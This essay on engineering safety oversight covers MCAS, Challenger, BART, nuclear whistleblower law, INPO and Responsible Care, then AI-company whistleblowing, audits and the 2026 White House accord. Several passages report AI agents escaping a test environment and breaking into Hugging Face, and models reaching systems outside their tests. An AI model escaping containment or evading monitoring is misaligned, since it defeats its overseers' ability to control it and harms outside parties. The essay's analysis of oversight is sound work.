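Boeing built the 737 MAX by updating an old airliner. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. In the first design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when there was both a high nose angle and a strong force on the aircraft. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.6 degrees.

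In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the second condition for activation, and let the software move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A single faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could keep activating after the pilots had corrected the stabiliser. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

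By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Some FAA staff knew MCAS had changed, but others who needed to know did not. The FAA group that set pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing it now worked at low speeds. An international team of regulators found in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups, so few people could see what the whole system might do.

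A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In both cases a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a software fix. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. So delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA had this estimate and the power to ground the aircraft.

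### Pressure on the people who approved the design

House of Representatives investigators obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who held FAA authority. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The international regulators also found signs of such pressure. The survey covered work in general, so it can't show that pressure led anyone to approve MCAS.

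In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. According to the House report, an employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed, even though this person saw the issue and had direct access to the regulator.

In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

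Despite criticism of delegation, a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound, and that the aircraft would not necessarily have been safer if the FAA had done more of the work itself. That conclusion is plausible for most of a 737, which has a very good safety record. It is less persuasive for a feature whose importance Boeing had a commercial reason to play down, because the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which features needed attention.

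### The 2020 reform and later reviews

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each company employee who exercises FAA authority, and lets those employees speak to the FAA directly. Managers who interfere with them can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must examine new safety-critical features before it delegates them.

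The law also created an expert panel to review manufacturers' safety culture. In February 2024, the panel reported that a reorganisation at Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the employees who act for the FAA. But Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their pay, or by ranking them unfavourably when deciding whom to furlough. The panel also found a disconnect between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Boeing says it has made changes in response to the panel's recommendations (AviationPros, *Boeing releases 4th annual safety report*, 2025).

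A month before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts that were supposed to hold it. This was a failure of manufacturing rather than certification, but it showed that fixing design approval had not fixed everything. The FAA then capped production. In 2019 it had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it gave back only part of that power in September 2025.

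### Money, reporting lines, information and power

The cases differ in what the people raising or reviewing concerns had to work with:

| Reviewers | Who paid them | Whom they answered to | What they knew | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Thiokol | Thiokol's managers | Cold slowed the seals, but they couldn't say by how much | Nothing without their managers' support |
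| NASA's safety staff, 2003 | Largely the shuttle programme | Managers at the field centres | That foam had hit the wing, but not how badly | Very little in practice |
| NASA's technical authorities, 2024 | Budgets outside the programme | A separate chain up to the administrator | Weeks of thruster tests, with no full explanation | They could object and appeal, but the administrator had the last word |
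| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Boeing | Boeing's managers, and the FAA on technical matters | Often only their own part of the system | Approval of the work delegated to them |

Separate budgets and reporting lines are probably the most useful reform, because they let a reviewer disagree with a project manager who has no power over her job. But they don't ensure that she gets the information she needs. Even a completely independent engineer would have struggled to object to MCAS if she had seen only the 2013 description, and Rocha needed images more than he needed a separate reporting line.

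The power to block a decision may matter less than it seems. The Boeing employees could withhold approval, but this did not stop MCAS. Thiokol also had something close to a veto, because Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice. Its engineers persuaded Lund to object to the launch, but about an hour later he and the other three managers withdrew the objection. A safety committee at an AI lab could also back down if its members are responsible for meeting the release date.

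## Engineers who object, and what happens to them

When management overrules a reviewer, or nobody asks for a review, an engineer who thinks the work is dangerous can still take her objection to someone else. Engineering codes often require her to, but the societies that wrote them can rarely protect her from the consequences.

### The route an objection takes

Suppose the insulin pump company ships the overnight updates, and its lead engineer comes to agree with the reviewer who opposed them. She would normally go to her supervisor first, and would lose little beyond some goodwill. If he does nothing, she can go to a more senior manager, but then she is telling his boss that he was wrong while he still has a say in her pay.

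A board member or a regulator has more power over the company. Some laws protect employees who report to regulators, but using them can mean hiring a lawyer and waiting for years. Staying anonymous is also hard. If only five people knew that two test pumps had stalled, the company can guess who reported it. The engineer's last resort is the press. The company may respond to publicity within days, but she could lose her legal protection, be sued for breach of confidence and struggle to find another job in a small industry.

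An engineer who objects to a pump's software will need evidence to persuade a board member or a journalist, because neither can judge the software unaided. Most of that evidence belongs to the company. If she copies test results to show an outsider, she may break a rule, and her employer can fire her for that.

### Three engineers at BART

Around 1970 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was building a railway around San Francisco with trains that would drive themselves. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, thought the contractor, Westinghouse, was not testing the control system enough and that BART was supervising it poorly. They told their managers repeatedly, without effect.

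In late 1971 Hjortsvang circulated an unsigned memo, and the three men took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. A consulting engineer looked at the system and agreed with them. Helix gave the material to a local newspaper, and in February 1972 the board voted 10 to 2 to support management. When managers went looking for the source, the engineers denied being involved. In early March BART fired all three without giving written reasons.

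BART opened that September. On 2 October a faulty crystal in the control equipment made a train speed up when it should have slowed down for the end of the line at Fremont. The train ran off the track, injuring several people. The engineers had not predicted that fault, but the accident supported their complaint about testing. State investigators examined the system, and BART had to keep its trains much further apart than planned. The engineers' warnings had not changed the decision to open, but they helped bring about the scrutiny that followed.

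Hjortsvang went 14 months without full-time work, Bruder eight months and Blankenzee almost five. Bruder had to sell his house. The three men sued for $875,000 and settled for a total of $75,000, partly because their denials had weakened their case.

The professional societies gave them mixed support. *Divided Loyalties*, a 1980 book on the case, describes how a local chapter of the California Society of Professional Engineers took up their cause while others in the society resisted. The electrical engineers' society, the IEEE, submitted a brief in the lawsuit arguing that an engineer's duty to protect the public should count as an implied term of the employment contract. That would have given the paramount clause legal force, but the parties settled and the court never ruled on it. The IEEE gave the three men an award for service in the public interest in 1978, six years after they lost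 their jobs.

### Roger Boisjoly after Challenger

Boisjoly, the seal specialist who had opposed the *Challenger* launch, testified to the presidential commission in February 1986 and gave it his memos. Thiokol did not fire him, but it kept him away from NASA while it redesigned the joint, even though he had spent the previous year working on the joint's seals. In May the commission's chairman, William Rogers, publicly rebuked Thiokol for appearing to punish engineers who had been right.

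Thiokol was a major employer in that part of Utah, and some of Boisjoly's colleagues and neighbours shunned him. He went on sick leave in July, diagnosed with post-traumatic stress, and never returned to his job. A court dismissed his lawsuits against the company in 1988. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award the same year, and he made a new career as a forensic engineer and a lecturer on ethics.

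Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project, had refused to sign the launch recommendation and also testified. Thiokol moved him to a lesser job. After members of Congress threatened the company's future contracts, Thiokol put him in charge of the booster redesign. This suggests that outsiders can protect an objector if they control something the employer wants, though few objectors have support from Congress.

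### How common retaliation is

Boisjoly and the BART engineers are well known partly because they suffered, so their stories can't show what usually happens. Survey estimates of how often people face retaliation vary widely. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. In a large Australian study of public servants, published in 2008, about 22% of those who reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, put the rate of retaliation against US workers who reported misconduct at 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020.

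Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large American corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

Much of this variation comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted. Respondents usually decide for themselves what counts as retaliation, which can range from being snubbed to being fired. Studies of public fraud cases leave out problems that a manager quietly fixed. The evidence suggests that someone who reports an ordinary problem to her manager will usually keep her job, while someone who publicly accuses her employer of something serious may well lose it. None of these studies focused on engineers who object to unsafe designs.

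### Legal protection for nuclear workers

Congress has protected American nuclear workers from retaliation since 1978, under what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The law covers employees of plant operators and their contractors who report a safety problem to their employer or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and those who refuse to break nuclear safety law. A worker who suffers retaliation can take these steps:

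1. She files a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days.
2. She shows that her report was a "contributing factor" in what the employer did to her.
3. The employer then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.
4. If she wins, the department can order the employer to give her back her job, with lost pay and compensation.
5. If the department has not made a final decision within a year, she can go to a federal court.

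The "contributing factor" test matters because objectors often give their employers another reason to fire them. Vera English worked in a laboratory at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina and complained that colleagues were not cleaning up uranium spills. In 1984 she left some contamination on a table, marked it with red tape, and showed her supervisor days later that nobody had removed it. The company punished her for knowingly failing to clean it up, and she lost her job. A Labor Department judge found that General Electric had retaliated against her illegally, but the department dismissed her complaint because she had missed the 30-day filing deadline, which Congress lengthened in 1992.

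The Labor Department has usually received only a few dozen complaints a year under the nuclear law, and its investigators rarely find in the worker's favour. Across all the whistleblower laws the department enforced, GAO found that workers got a favourable result in about a fifth of the cases closed in 2007, nearly always through a settlement. That could mean that many complaints are weak or that the laws don't protect workers well. Settlements make it harder to tell which, because they end cases without a ruling on what happened.

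The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't give a worker their job back, but it can fine a plant or keep it shut. George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, objected that the operator was moving hot fuel into a storage pool much sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. He spent about two years trying to persuade the company before he went to the NRC, and *Time* put his story on its cover in March 1996. All three of Millstone's reactors were soon out of service. The NRC then required the company to have an independent organisation oversee how it handled employees' concerns, and fined the company $2.1 million in 1997. The objection changed how the plant operated, but only after Galatis went to the regulator and the press. NRC staff had known about the fuel practice for years, so having a regulator was not enough by itself.

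### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

No comparable law covered AI companies in 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

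After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Former employee Jacob Hilton credited the company for this, but The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quotes his warning that staff could still fear "being fired and sued for damages". The reversal came within days, far faster than anything at BART or Millstone, but it required little of OpenAI, which did not have to delay or alter a product.

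On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and a promise not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

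OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A group of US senators noticed that the company required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation, and asked in their *Letter to OpenAI*, on Senator Schatz's website, whether it followed such rules itself.

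Earlier that year, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. According to *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner said he had previously received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. He also said he was told that the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned. The official reason was mainly that he had shown a planning document to outside researchers. If his account is right, even raising a concern with the company's own board counted against him.

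### California's law and company policies

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally protected some whistleblowers at companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of several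 ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

An employee who sues has to meet the same "contributing factor" test as a nuclear worker. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and report to their directors every quarter.

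The provisions have large gaps. They do not cover contractors or a product engineer who discovers a danger outside her job, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal acts. They also do not protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside research group. An employee's concern about a chatbot that harms users one at a time would probably not meet the catastrophic-risk test.

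A company can offer more protection than the law requires. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on evidence up to early June 2026. Three of the index's four measures of governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four failed. The index recommended that the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek establish and publicise a whistleblower policy.

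The institute's comments on Meta are more useful than the grades. It considered Meta's written policy reasonable, but said the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. This is decoupling of the kind Meyer and Rowan described. An employee deciding whether to speak up is likely to pay more attention to what happened to the last person who did than to the written policy.

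### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently, and Wang was a programme manager.

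OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company denied that it fires people for raising concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting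 room, so the company had reason to worry about security.

On 8 October, the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling information or being the source of a news article about whether OpenAI could monitor its newest model. They said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

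Each also described the reason OpenAI gave. Korbak said the company told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said this implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the reason given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

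OpenAI replied the next day that it stood by its decision. But it agreed with the letter that the whole industry had to commit to keeping advanced models monitorable, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, perhaps for legal or security reasons, so nobody outside the company can compare them with its rules. Because the messages disappeared, neither side has a record of what the researchers told Greenblatt. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone with fewer outside contacts. The tests in the nuclear law and SB 53 both address that possibility, but SB 53 does not list METR or Redwood among those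 an employee may report to.

The firings could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. Someone whose job includes talking to auditors needs to know which conversations are allowed, and she can't learn that from a dismissal without a public explanation. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them.

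### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products, finding problems and improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He also argued that the failures were growing as AI became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of back-up and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

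Robinson called his former colleagues smart and well-meaning, but thought the company's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

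Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and knew its launches well. But his essay criticized the company's culture, which makes the criticism difficult to test against any one decision. The essay can't have caused OpenAI to shelve its GPT-6.1 Astra model, because the company had done so a few days earlier, after the model failed safety tests.

### Whether anyone acts on a warning in time

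A more specific warning came months before the Hugging Face breach. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. At the end of October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Detecting an attack in a replay is easier than detecting it live, because the engineers who built the monitors already knew what had happened. Still, the result suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to act.

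The two employees used the channel that companies say they prefer. Like the BART memos and Boisjoly's, their warning mattered mainly as evidence in a later inquiry. In all three cases, the people who rejected the warning were also responsible for a schedule. At Millstone, the decision changed once the objection reached people who did not need the plant to keep running.

Warnings that managers act on rarely become public, though. If the OpenAI executives had agreed to delay the tests for a month, there might have been no breach and no article about the warning.

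### Confidentiality as a safety measure

AI companies argue that they need confidentiality for safety as well as profit. A leaked model design could help a rival government or a company with weaker safeguards, and a description of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. If each employee decides alone what is safe to share, confidentiality depends on the least careful one. OpenAI said after the dismissals that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

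This is a strong argument against publishing technical secrets, and the signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that companies should be able to protect them. It is a much weaker argument for keeping concerns from people who can handle secrets. Nuclear plants have security plans that a saboteur could use, but their workers can report a problem to the NRC without publishing those plans. The argument also doesn't justify a ban on criticism like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, since a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work.

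METR's position is harder to resolve because an outside investigator needs sensitive information but works for neither the company nor the government. A company could agree with the investigator beforehand on what staff may share and through which channel, and keep a record of what they send. If the company later accused an employee of breaking those rules, someone outside the dispute could check the record before the company fired her.

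## Inspection by outsiders: nuclear power and the chemical industry

Outsiders inspect American nuclear plants every couple of years, whether or not an employee has complained. Some inspectors work for the government, and others for a private institute that the industry set up to police itself. When he left OpenAI, David Robinson wanted AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's care. The chemical industry also tried to police itself, with much weaker results.

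### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The operators there had made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they caught it in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged the company to send out clearer instructions, but the instructions never reached Three Mile Island.

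Before the end of 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and share lessons from accidents. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant has belonged to it since.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes how the companies saw their position after Three Mile Island. If the worst-run plant in the country had an accident, the public and the government might turn against all the companies, so a well-run company had a strong interest in how the others ran their plants.

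### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people visiting each plant about every two years. Many team members are operators and managers on loan from other power companies. The teams study the plant's data, watch people work, and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They judge the plant against standards that often go beyond federal rules, and check whether it fixed the problems from the last visit.

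The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant a score from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The scores grew out of a meeting of chief executives in 1983. By 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

INPO keeps its scores from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed them every company's results by name. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among the people whose businesses he was endangering. Rees considered this embarrassment one of INPO's most effective sanctions.

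Bad scores also cost money. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a chapter in which INPO says its evaluations affect members' insurance rates. The industry's mutual insurer reads the evaluation reports. INPO can also suspend a member, though as of 2007 it had never needed to. Suspension would make it hard for the company to get insurance, which federal rules require plants to have.

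INPO can't order a plant to shut down, but the federal regulator, the NRC, can. The two organisations work separately, and the NRC checks compliance with the law. If INPO finds a violation that the company must report, it tells the company first. If the company then doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

The nuclear companies that INPO inspects pay dues that fund most of its budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives fill most of its board. But a company can't switch to a more lenient institute, and it can't negotiate its fee because INPO bases dues on the number of plants and reactors each company has. Unlike a commercial research review board, INPO therefore has little reason to fear losing customers.

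INPO defends the secrecy by saying that workers speak frankly only if they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively. That is plausible, but the secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether INPO was right about a plant or went easy on it.

### Peach Bottom

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. Some had also been playing video games on duty. According to Rees, INPO had been warning the owner, Philadelphia Electric, about the plant's management for years, with little effect.

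The company's plan for reopening focused on the operators and the plant's managers. INPO thought the problems started with corporate management. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's leaders that the operators' behaviour was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and that corporate management had failed to deal with problems it knew about. Within months, both the president and the chairman of Philadelphia Electric had left. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

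INPO is one of the few private inspectors that have helped to remove the head of a large company. But its criticism achieved little while Peach Bottom was still running and earning money. It worked once the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed to persuade people that it had changed. The NRC's order had at first led to a plan that left the top executives in place, so removing the company's head probably took both the order and INPO's criticism.

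### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water inside.

The damage had built up over several years while INPO and the NRC regularly inspected the plant. In 2000, the company's own staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and the company restarted the reactor without cleaning them all off.

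The NRC nearly found the hole sooner. In autumn 2001 its staff knew that reactors of this type could have cracked nozzles, and drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop planned for the end of March, and the two agreed on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had accepted that date largely to spare the company money.

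INPO calls Davis-Besse a defining moment for the industry. It told every plant to have its managers discuss the case and to investigate unexplained conditions, and its teams checked that they did. In 2003 it began special visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion. These changes were sensible, but they came after a very near miss at the plant. Peer inspectors are good at noticing where a plant falls short of normal practice, but they are less likely to notice a danger that most of the industry underestimates.

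### Whether the plants became safer

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. The improvement has lasted, although INPO's chapter in the NRC report notes a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024.

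These figures come from INPO, but they are too large to dismiss. The cause of the change is harder to establish. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Some plants were also sold to companies that competed in electricity markets, and *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) estimates that this raised their output by about 10%. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members.

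Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant that rarely stops may be in excellent condition, or its managers may be putting off an inspection, as Davis-Besse's managers did. The NRC's ratings don't help much in telling plants apart, because 90 of the 95 operating reactors got the top rating for 2025 (Nuclear News' *Power & Operations*, 2026).

Rees's interviews and the Peach Bottom case make it likely that INPO deserves some of the credit, but nobody has measured how much.

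### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a major accident of its own in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to a set of principles and to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely, and they reported their own progress. For more than a decade, the American association did not require outside checks of these reports or expel members for failing to follow the codes.

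Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing American chemical companies that belonged to the association with others that did not, from 1987 to 1996. They used data from a federal register in which factories must report releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type.

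Companies with higher emissions for their size and type were more likely to be members. Emissions were falling across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

Members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not capture, so the study can't prove that joining made a company worse. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used a method designed to deal with this problem and reached a similar result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. They estimated that members' factories produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable factories outside the programme.

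In a companion study, the same two researchers estimated that taking part in Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a factory by about two-thirds, a much more encouraging result. One possible reason is that an explosion harms the company that has it and brings bad publicity to the whole industry, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may not know which factory it came from. If so, a voluntary programme can work without much enforcement where companies already have good reason to fear the harm.

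In the early 2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether this helped. The certificate confirms that a company has procedures for managing its environmental and safety risks and follows them. Decoupling is still possible, because the certificate sets no limit on emissions. A company could follow every procedure, pass the audit and pollute as much as before.

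### Why the nuclear programme was stronger

The shared fear was stronger in nuclear power, where a few dozen companies ran similar reactors that the public thought of as one technology. The chemical industry had far more companies making very different products, so a paint manufacturer could reasonably expect to stay in business after a disaster at another company's pesticide plant.

But fear alone would probably not have been enough, since Bhopal frightened chemical companies too. INPO inspected the plants, and its reports affected insurance and executives' reputations. The NRC could close a plant that ignored those reports. It also helped that most power companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they could lend engineers to one another and tell one another about their mistakes without losing customers.

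### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading AI companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which began work in 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The capabilities of concern include helping someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

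This resembles the part of INPO's work that could have warned Three Mile Island's operators about the stuck valve. AI companies may need it for similar reasons. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. The disclosures don't show whether an early warning from one company could have prevented the incidents at the others.

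INPO does much more than share information. Its members must act on its most important reports about past events, and its inspectors check whether they did. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is about exchanging information and includes nothing like INPO's plant visits or scores. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating the three activities in its title as one, because each serves a different purpose. A company's membership in the Forum is therefore weak evidence that anyone checks its work.

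### Proposals for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes what a serious inspection would involve. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential information, including a model's internals, how the company trained it, and records of safety decisions. They would examine the whole company, not just its released products, because a model can cause harm while only employees are using it.

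The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, roughly the best that happens now, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced companies to reach it soon. Nobody yet knows how to achieve the third level or the fourth, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

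Another difficulty is that AI systems change faster than nuclear plants, which change little between visits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want automatic monitoring between inspections and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and companies to use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain business from such a system. The proposed rules would restrict those organisations too, which makes the proposal more credible.

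### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino, they agreed to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
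2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that second date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

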